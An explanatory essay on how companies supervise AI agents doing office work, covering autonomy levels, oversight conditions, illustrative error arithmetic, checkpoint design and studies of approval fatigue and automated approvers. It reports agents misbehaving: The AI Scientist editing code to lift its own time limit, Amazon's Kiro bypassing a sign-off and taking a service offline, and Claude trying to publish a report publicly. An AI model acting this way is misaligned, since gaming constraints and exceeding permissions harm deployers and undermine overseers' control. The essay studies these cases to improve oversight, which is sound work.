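# Human supervision of AI agents that do office work: what the "human in the loop" model assumes and when it holds

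## What "human in the loop" means when an AI agent does office work

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, acting on files, accounts or other people. Companies use agents for payments, research, drafting, customer correspondence and, most of all, software work, which accounts for about half of agents' tool calls on Anthropic's public API. The usual safeguard is a human supervisor who monitors the agent, approves or corrects its work, and steps in when it makes a mistake.

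People use "human in the loop" loosely. Strictly, it means that the agent cannot complete certain steps until a person has acted. If the agent proceeds by itself while a person watches and may intervene, the person is *on* the loop. For example, an accounts clerk who must release each payment is in the loop, and payments wait while she is at lunch. If she only watches outgoing payments and can stop them, she is on the loop, and they continue while she is away. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines the phrase more widely, as any approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. By that definition the clerk is in the loop in both cases, so buyers of a product sold with a human in the loop may want to ask whether the work stops when the human does nothing.

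### How an agent turns a goal into actions

Definitions of an agent vary, but most describe a system that acts in some environment, on a user's behalf, through several steps (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*). *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, explains how such a system works. A large language model interprets the user's goal and breaks it down into a plan. An action layer then carries out the plan with tools, memory and outside services. The run produces an output and a trace, a record of the agent's steps, reasons and results that the supervisor can read.

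An ordinary payroll program follows a written procedure, but an agent told to pay this month's suppliers must decide for itself what counts as a valid invoice, what to do about a missing purchase order and whether to ask anyone. Passi and Singh say that the user delegates discretion as well as action. They call the space between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its testers had set a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

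A person can take part in this process at four places:

- before the work, by setting the goal, the permissions and the limits (for instance, known suppliers only);
- at the plan, by reading and amending what the agent proposes to do;
- during execution, by watching, answering questions, approving single actions or stopping the run;
- at the result, by checking the output and, if need be, the trace behind it.

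A checkpoint is any point at which a person must or may decide. Passi and Singh call involvement before execution steering, involvement during it real-time monitoring, and review afterwards post-hoc auditing. The timing of a checkpoint matters. If the clerk sees in the plan that the agent will treat credit notes as invoices, one correction fixes every case. If she sees it in the results, she has much firmer evidence that something is wrong, but some of the money may already have been paid out.

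A checkpoint that exists only in company policy may not constrain the agent. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 documented incidents, including one from 2025 in which Kiro, an Amazon agent, was assigned to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. Because Kiro's permissions let it make the change without the sign-off, nobody was in the loop in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) has configured the agent, and not only on the model. Their corpus contains only failures, so it cannot show how often each configuration fails.

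### Where the phrase comes from

Engineers faced this problem before AI agents existed, in supervisory control, where an operator directs a machine that does part of the work by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that a company builds for itself, traces graded scales of automation to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale, and the car industry's SAE levels of driving automation are a related scale.

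Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three traditions behind "human in the loop" that have since merged, each of which gives the human a different job. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses are used for further training. An accounts clerk who works with an agent may do all three jobs: she looks out for wrong invoices, releases payments, and makes corrections that may help to train the next model.

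These jobs make different demands. Watching for unintended harm takes sustained attention, whereas authorising a payment takes a considered decision at one moment. Training takes many answers, and a few careless ones are tolerable there but not in a payment run. A firm that points to thousands of human clicks a day has shown that people are supplying training answers, but it has shown little about whether they are watching for harm or considering each payment.

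The older fields' findings about human attention may well apply to office work too, but the people and machines they studied were different. As Wang and colleagues observe, supervisory control dealt with trained operators of automation that had a fixed function. Office agents have ordinary users, who lack that training and hand over open-ended tasks in everyday language. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these users also have to pursue their own goals with the agent while policing it.

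### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is a successor to the ten levels for undersea equipment. It sorts AI agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper uses the same example at every level, a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keeps the model and its tools constant. The right-hand column below applies these roles to an invented invoice agent.

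| User's role | Research agent | Invoice agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | The clerk processes each invoice and asks the agent to look up details |
| Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time | The clerk takes the disputed invoices and the agent the routine ones |
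| Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise | The agent works through the batch and asks how to book unfamiliar purchases |
| Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | The agent asks the clerk to release payments above a set amount |
| Observer | The agent finishes the report alone; the user can read logs and switch the agent off | The agent pays everything; the clerk can read the log or shut the agent down |

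Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs all day in the background. This is the most useful idea in the paper for deployers, because they can adopt a better model without giving the agent more autonomy.

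Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user, so the "approver" may be automated, with a model allowing or blocking actions in place of a person. They also concede that neighbouring levels can carry much the same risk. If an agent needs only a simple approval to take a harmful action, it is hardly safer than one that needs none. They leave open the question of how to keep an approver from "meaningless rubber stamping".

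The observer is on the loop, but their only control is an emergency switch that halts everything, so a clerk who spots one bad payment must either stop the whole day's invoices or let the payment go through. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Their case for using them is that some material is so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. This is possible, but a deployer would have to demonstrate it for the task in question. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and autonomy scales, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous.

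Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by running it on test tasks, first without help, then with approvals, then with consultation, and so on until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish, but not whether the helper would notice if it finished a task incorrectly. Most of the safety case for human supervision depends on the helper noticing such errors.

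### What the makers promise

When OpenAI released an agent for the general public in July 2025, it told users, "Most importantly, you're always in control." *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which OpenAI has since marked as outdated, explained that the agent would request permission before consequential actions and that the user could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop it at any point. The agent asked for confirmation before a purchase, and users had to actively supervise certain critical tasks, such as sending emails, in what OpenAI called Watch Mode. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, whether or not a user was supervising.

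Agents released in 2026 do more and work for longer. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced shared agents for teams. These agents work within "permissions and controls set by their organization", so the employer holds part of the control. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that, according to OpenAI, users decide what the agent can access, when it checks in and which actions require their consent.

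At its DevDay conference on 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that work around the clock. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* quotes the company as saying that they come with "built-in rules" about when to go ahead alone and when to ask the user first. Users can also write Custom Rules, which, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, determine which actions a Dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may not take at all. An automatic review checks any action that could affect accounts or share information against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements, and users still do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password. In an example from OpenAI, a tester's Dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

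OpenAI still emphasises that users can step in at any time, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, and Engadget reports that they can open a Dot's cloud computer whenever they like to see what it is doing. But being able to step in gives users less control over an agent that works through the night than over one they sit and watch. Much of the control now comes from rules the user writes before the work begins, and software does some of the checking.

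This is not obviously a step backwards, because some limits protect the user whether or not she is paying attention. When a Dot looks for useful work unprompted, it can read from connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot send messages, change content or control a browser. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that the user's Custom Rules cannot lift this restriction. But the article also reports that, as of 30 September, users could not view or edit the individual memories that a Dot keeps, so they could not see some of what shapes its work.

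### The assumptions behind the promise

Permission requests, pause buttons and rules all give a person an opportunity to act, but they prevent harm only if four things happen in order: the error is visible in what the system shows the supervisor, she looks at it, she recognises it as an error, and she stops it in time. A company that mentions only the stop button when it announces a product is assuming that the first three will happen.

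Two published lists of conditions cover nearly the same ground. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk. They argue that a person in charge of oversight is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
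- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would bring about.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and follow through. Someone whose job is so dull that her mind cannot help wandering lacks it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, and no other interest outweighs that wish.

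Passi and Singh also name four components. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do and how it fails. Observation is seeing and interpreting its intermediate steps as well as its output. Control is the means of directing it, such as limits on tools and data. Intervention is stepping in before errors compound, and it depends on the other three. The table matches both lists to the links in the chain and gives each link a probability, which the example below uses.

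| Link in the chain | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Chance (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is visible | Epistemic access | Observation | 0.9 |
| The supervisor looks at it | Self-control, fitting intentions | Observation | 0.8 |
| She recognises it | Epistemic access | Knowledge | 0.7 |
| She stops it in time | Causal power, fitting intentions | Control, intervention | 0.95 |

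The main mismatch is that Passi and Singh's components leave out what the supervisor wants, which Sterz and colleagues include. Sterz and colleagues also describe how the wrong intentions can arise in a conscientious employee. In their example, a manager must guard against unfairness in a hiring system and also invite only the best candidates, and these duties may conflict. A clerk whose employer judges her by the number of invoices paid on time is in a similar position, since every invoice she holds back counts against her. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which uses the same four conditions, argues that designers may be unable to prevent conflicting interests but can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying. Passi and Singh focus instead on the organisation, which must give the supervisor time, training and authority if the supervisor is to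 do more than take the blame.

Sterz and colleagues derive their list from a conceptual argument, and Passi and Singh draw on observation of scientists at work. Neither list includes measurements. Sterz and colleagues find the research mixed on whether people meet the conditions. Critics can cite people who accept faulty outputs or override correct ones, while defenders can cite operators who caught the machine's errors and a growing understanding of what helps them do so. The lists are most useful as a guide to what a deployer would have to check.

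### The chain in numbers

Suppose an agent handles 200 supplier invoices a day. It reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and prepares the payment. It mishandles 2% of them, or four a day, for example by paying a bill twice or using an out-of-date bank account. One supervisor oversees the agent and can hold any payment before it goes out. All the figures here, including the chances in the table, are invented for illustration.

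Each chance applies only to errors that have passed the link before. Of all errors, 90% leave some sign on the supervisor's screen. She looks at 80% of those, recognises 70% of the ones she looks at, and stops 95% of the ones she recognises. The share of errors that she stops is therefore

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48.

She stops 48% of the errors, or slightly under two a day. Slightly more than two a day get through, which comes to about 520 mishandled invoices over 250 working days. A manager who looked at any one step alone might be fairly content with it. But the share of errors stopped is the product of the success rates at each step, so it can never be higher than the lowest of those rates and is usually a good deal lower.

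By the same arithmetic, this supervisor would gain more from help in recognising errors than from a better stop button. A perfect stop button would raise the last chance from 0.95 to 1, and her share from 48% to 50%. If she recognised 90% of the errors she looks at instead of 70%, her share would rise to 62%. Yet the most common approach in the systems that Passi and Singh observed was to emphasise intervention, and at times control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is often easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

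Work done before the agent starts can matter as much as anything the supervisor does later. If tighter limits on the agent halved its errors from four a day to two, and the supervisor stopped the same share as before, about one a day would get through. To get the same result by supervision alone, she would have to stop 74% of the four.

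## Choosing the work to hand over and the points where a person decides

A company that supervises an AI agent usually assumes that checking the agent's work takes less time than having a person do it, and that someone can identify the dangerous steps in advance. Each assumption holds for some office work but not all. The company can test the first assumption with a small trial and a calculation that starts with how often the agent gets the job right.

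### How often agents finish office work to a professional standard

Two benchmarks compare agents with paid professionals, and their results differ widely. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, is built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. At its launch in September 2025, graders in blind tests rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time, as Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported. Later models score far higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

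The other benchmark is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published less than a year later, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

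GPT-5.5 therefore reaches a professional standard 84.9% of the time on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work probably explains much of the gap. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation, audio and 3D modelling, which most offices never do, and report writing and data retrieval were among the few things the first agents did well on it. GDPval is probably the closer match for an accounts department. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that agents can do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that involves direct contact with clients, so its scores don't show how well an agent would answer customers.

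Neither benchmark's figures cover the newest models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists no GDPval score. It reports a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. By OpenAI's own figures, agents are still improving quickly, but even the new model falls short on more than half of that test.

None of these scores is an error rate. A report can be better than the expert's and still contain a wrong figure, or lose the comparison and still be usable. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the original GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% of the time on Excel files but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Giving the agent only short jobs is not a safe rule, because agents on the Remote Labor Index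 were no less successful on jobs that took humans longer.

A trial on the company's own work, with people judging the results, is the better guide. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. Trials also need to be fairly large. If an agent mishandles four invoices out of 200, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%.

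### When checking costs less than doing

Once a deployer has an error rate, it can estimate how much working time each item takes under supervision:

expected time = r + e·d·h + e·(1 − d)·c

The supervisor spends time r reviewing each item. The agent's error rate is e, and she stops a share d of the errors. When she stops one, she does the item again by hand, which takes time h. When she misses one, somebody loses time c dealing with the consequences.

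The supervisor of the invoice agent stops 48% of its errors, and the agent mishandles 2% of invoices. Suppose that a review takes 1.5 minutes and that processing an invoice by hand takes 6. If a missed error costs an hour, the expected time per invoice is

1.5 + 0.02 × 0.48 × 6 + 0.02 × 0.52 × 60 ≈ 2.2 minutes.

If a missed error adds ten hours of work, the expected time is 7.8 minutes, and the company would do better to process the invoices by hand. For comparison, the table also includes an agent that nobody checks and a clerk who makes mistakes. All the figures are illustrative.

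| Time lost to a missed error | Agent, unchecked | Agent, supervised | By hand, no errors | By hand, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 min | 2.2 min | 6.0 min | 6.6 min |
| 5 hours | 6.0 min | 4.7 min | 6.0 min | 9.0 min |
| 10 hours | 12.0 min | 7.8 min | 6.0 min | 12.0 min |

When a missed error wastes only an hour, supervising the agent takes far less time overall than having a clerk do the work, but more than leaving the agent unsupervised. The supervisor spends 1.5 minutes on every invoice to prevent fewer than one error per hundred invoices. With these numbers, and a clerk who never makes mistakes, supervision takes the least time only if a missed error wastes between about 2.7 and 7.1 hours. Below that range, the company saves time by letting the errors through, and above it, the clerk should do the work.

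That upper limit depends heavily on the assumption that handwork is free of errors. If the clerk mishandles a share m of the invoices, handwork takes h + m·c. In the ten-hour case, handwork and supervision both take 7.8 minutes if m is 0.3%. If m is 1%, handwork takes 12 minutes and supervision still takes 7.8. (This ignores the small chance that the clerk makes a mistake when she redoes one of the agent's invoices.) So to judge whether an agent is good enough, a company also needs to know its clerks' error rate, which it may never have measured.

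The review time and the share of errors stopped also depend on each other. Suppose the supervisor could stop 90% of errors by spending 4 minutes on each invoice. If a missed error adds an hour of work, the slower review raises the expected time from 2.2 minutes to 4.2. If it adds ten hours, the slower review cuts the expected time from 7.8 minutes to 5.3, which is less than even a flawless clerk would take. A target for the number of reviews per hour would push the supervisor towards the quick review in both cases.

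How long a proper check takes depends on the work. Some of the failed projects in the Remote Labor Index contained empty or corrupt files, which anyone can spot in seconds. But GPT-5.5 also delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, and a reviewer had to open the 3D model to discover that the picture did not show that model. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twelve employees of a technology firm checked answers that an agent had found on the web. They needed almost four minutes per answer on average, under a soft limit of five. If a person could have answered the question in three minutes, checking the agent's answer would have taken longer than doing the work, even if the agent made no errors.

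The formula can also mislead because c is an average. If 99 out of 100 missed errors waste ten minutes each and the last wastes 400 hours, the average is a little over four hours, almost all of it due to one error. A company that gives every item the same review will spend nearly all of its effort on errors that hardly matter. It can do better if it can tell beforehand which actions could lead to the 400-hour error.

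### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a scale of harm for the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Zero is a fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Seven is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and ten is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Anthropic used the scale to grade past sessions, but the same idea can help a deployer decide in advance where to place checkpoints.

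It helps to consider stakes and reversibility separately. Nobody can unsend a birthday email to a client, but the stakes are too low for it to need approval. A tax return can have high stakes even where the law allows the company to amend it. The sorting below is illustrative.

| Action | What a mistake can cost | Can the company undo it? | A reasonable checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft in a private folder | A few minutes | Yes, until someone relies on it | Check the draft before use |
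| Email to a customer | Embarrassment, a binding promise or a leak | No, though it can send a correction | Approve if it makes an offer or contains personal data |
| Payment to a supplier | The amount paid | Only if the bank or recipient cooperates | Approve above a set amount, or if the bank details are new |
| Filing with an authority | Penalties and legal liability | Sometimes, by amendment | A person reviews and submits it |

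The type of action is only a rough guide to its risk. Anthropic gives the example of a "push", which copies code to another location. A push is routine if the destination is the team's private repository, but a leak if the destination is public. Similarly, when an office agent emails the salary list, the result can be harmless or disastrous depending on the address. A rule that checks the recipient and the attachment will work better than a rule about emails in general.

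Some dangerous actions also look harmless when the agent takes them. If the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details to the wrong account, no money moves and anyone could change them back in a minute. But every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account and still matches the company's records. A company that requires approval for payments but not for changes to bank details checks one step too late.

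An agent may also take a step that nobody thought to list. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The company says an automated check stopped it. A supervisor who approved an upload to the internal drive would have had no reason to write a rule about public websites.

There is a good argument for listing what the agent may do rather than what it may not. If the list permits only certain actions, such as paying known suppliers up to a set amount or writing to addresses within the company, the agent has to ask before doing anything else, including harmful things that nobody thought to forbid. The drawback is that the agent interrupts people more often, especially in the first weeks, when the list is short.

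### Comparing the checkpoints

Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day. It writes one plan for the day and takes five actions on each invoice, the last being the payment.

| Checkpoint | Decisions a day | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 1,000 | Stopping a wrong step before it takes effect | Mistakes that show only when one looks at several steps together |
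| The plan | 1 | Correcting a rule that would affect many invoices | Whatever the agent decides later |
| Irreversible actions only | 200 | Holding a wrong payment before the money leaves | Earlier mistakes that make the payment look right |
| The result | 200 | Comparing the finished entry with the invoice | Nothing in principle, but it comes after the payment |

Approving every action is less safe than it appears. At ten seconds each, the thousand approvals would take almost three hours and leave the supervisor no time to open a single invoice. Restricting approval to irreversible actions saves less time here than elsewhere, because every invoice ends in a payment. Such actions are rare in most agent work. Anthropic has estimated that they make up about 0.8% of the total, and an agent that spends its day researching and drafting might take only a few.

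These options can be combined. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets users edit the plan before it runs, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. Someone buying museum tickets can edit the plan to prefer the museums' official websites, then approve the payment at the end. For the invoices, a person could similarly review one plan each morning, approve large or unusual payments, and check a sample of the rest.

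The plan is the easiest of these checkpoints to review, and there is some evidence that people take it seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, which ask them to allow a particular action. The company takes the 3% as a sign that many users click through the prompts reflexively.

The comparison suggests that people will push back when an agent asks them about something they care about and can judge. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before any work has been done, and is easy to send back with a comment. But a rejection rate doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes people catch. If 39% of plans needed changes and 3% of commands were dangerous, users paying perfect attention could have produced both figures. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts concern safe, routine commands, which users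 are right to approve. Many users also have standing rules that let certain commands through without a prompt, so the 3% covers only the commands that still trigger one. And a user who rejects a plan may have spotted a mistake or may have changed her mind about what she wants.

Separating these explanations requires knowing which plans and commands were actually faulty. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a test, and the testers caught few of them. It gives no such figure for plans. The company also published the two rejection rates when it announced that it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated approver, so it had an interest in making the prompts look bad.

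Involving users in an agent's planning does not support appropriate trust, according to Grunde-McLaughlin et al.'s summary of a 2025 experiment by He et al. Trust is appropriate when people accept an agent's correct results and reject its incorrect ones. A person can therefore improve a plan and still misjudge the result. One reason may be that a sensible plan makes a wrong result look credible. When Grunde-McLaughlin et al. showed people finished work, one participant accepted a wrong answer because the steps the agent had followed from the plan seemed logical.

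Plans also leave out whatever the agent has not discovered yet. In the same research, participants asked Magentic-UI how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The aquarium charged different prices on different days and gave Washington State residents a discount. The agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere, and it often estimated the price for a child when it could not find it. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Participants could edit the plan, but it did not mention these choices because they came up only when the agent reached the website.

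One remedy is for the agent to ask the user. Participants liked it when Magentic-UI asked questions, preferably several at once, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every such choice would overburden users. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks only when the answer could change the outcome. If the user does not reply, it continues with sensible assumptions where appropriate and waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. This would save a lot of time if it works, but the model has to judge which decisions are consequential, so a model that fails to recognise a risky assumption will also fail to ask about it. The company using it still needs limits that apply regardless of the model's judgment, such as a cap on how much the agent can pay.

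### How developers divide up the work of oversight

The most detailed account of how people use these checkpoints at work comes from programming. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents every day. They found four kinds of oversight work, one for each point where a person can take part: *a priori control*, *co-planning*, *real-time monitoring* and *post hoc review*. One developer set limits beforehand by listing things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. At the planning stage, developers revised the agent's plans, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They rarely watched an agent at work, and they talked most about reviewing its results.

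The researchers asked separately about what happened before, during and after the agent's work, which partly shaped this division. Still, the interviews show that much of the oversight took place before the agent had done anything. The developers put effort into planning because they expected it to reduce review and repair later. Small tasks also limit the damage from a misunderstanding. An accounts department could likewise give the agent twenty invoices at a time, so that a misread rule affects at most twenty payments before someone checks.

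The developers may also have managed without monitoring because their tasks were small, so the agents finished quickly and there was little to watch. Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that longer and more complex tasks may be different. When developers noticed a problem midway, correcting the agent did not always help. One reported having to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Corrections after the agent had finished also created more work, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others, and the developers felt they had to review everything again. Each round of corrections therefore adds another r to the formula.

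The developers checked more when the stakes were higher, roughly as the formula recommends. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another, building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". If a mistake in a prototype wastes only a few minutes, it isn't worth spending much time on review.

The developers also took four shortcuts when they reviewed results. Some checked the agent's plan instead of its work, assuming that it had done what the plan said. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd. When they did not know the subject, they trusted the agent.

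Dhanorkar and colleagues think people will always need some way to cope with agents that produce more than they can read. They therefore don't regard the shortcuts as laziness, and they think it is more useful to ask which ones are safe enough. This is a fair defence, and it applies best to the tests. A developer can read a good test more quickly than the code, and the test gives the same result each time it is run. The plan is a weaker substitute, since agents do not always follow their plans.

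The 17 developers were experienced. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the developers' employers could mostly afford generous access to the tools. Other offices may find the work harder, partly because they have fewer tests to rely on. Accountants can check that totals agree and that a payment matches an invoice and a purchase order, but those checks can pass even when the money has gone to the wrong account. A letter to an unhappy customer has no such test, so someone has to read it.

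The habit of trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects matters most when a company chooses which work to hand over. One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier shipped a feature in it after reviewing lines that "looked legit". An office might similarly be tempted to give an agent the tax forms of a country whose rules none of its staff know, because help seems most valuable there. The review might be quick, but d would be close to zero, so the company would be paying for a supervisor and still carrying almost the same risk as without one.

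## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

When an agent shows a permission prompt, it waits until the supervisor answers. This puts her in the loop in the strict sense, but it protects the company only if she reads and judges each request, and there are good reasons to doubt that people continue to do this.

### Why people stop reading

Norman Mackworth (1948) asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report each double step. After the first half-hour, they missed more of them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about whether it happens because watchers tire or because their minds wander.

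People are also more likely to miss things when they rarely find any. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for objects in images, in a task modelled on baggage screening. The searchers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner, and this can happen even when they aren't tired.

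Repetition also makes people's approval less reliable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites 2010 research that found people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Psychologists call this habituation.

An agent's permission prompts are likely to cause all of these problems, since they look alike, arrive all day and nearly always concern harmless actions. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards for the same agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. It argues that the second, which most people would call safer, may be more dangerous because every needless request uses up attention that the person will need for a dangerous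 one.

Sometimes even reading the approval prompt carefully would not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. An accounts clerk has the same problem when asked to approve "send report.csv to the auditor" if she can't see what is in the file.

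### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how often people refuse a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

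Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated approver, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had allowed and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed level. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But even testers who had just started approved about five dangerous commands out of six, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the wrong approvals, and shorter sessions would not have helped much. The testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking through prompts, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

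The decline itself is also somewhat uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how late in the session the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been hastier to begin with.

### What users do in their own projects

In Anthropic's records of real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts during their own work, but most of the requests are probably safe. OpenAI's automated approver, which cannot get bored, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

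The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so the user sees no prompts. About 62% of users have used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", and therefore any Python program. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that experienced users approve everything automatically more often than new users do.

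At many companies, the supervisor has switched approval requests off. An automated approver may be much better than this, even if it is worse than a supervisor who considers every request.

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as damage to a live business system, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

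Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the flagging could have produced the gap. As an invented example, suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions and 24 of them end in serious harm. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones in each, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the kind of work they did. The comparison agrees with the experiment but adds little evidence.

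### Whether the result holds elsewhere

Anthropic gains from this finding because fewer prompts let its agent work longer without interruption. The company reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though Anthropic's interest is no reason to think the count of 143 is wrong. With so many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way.

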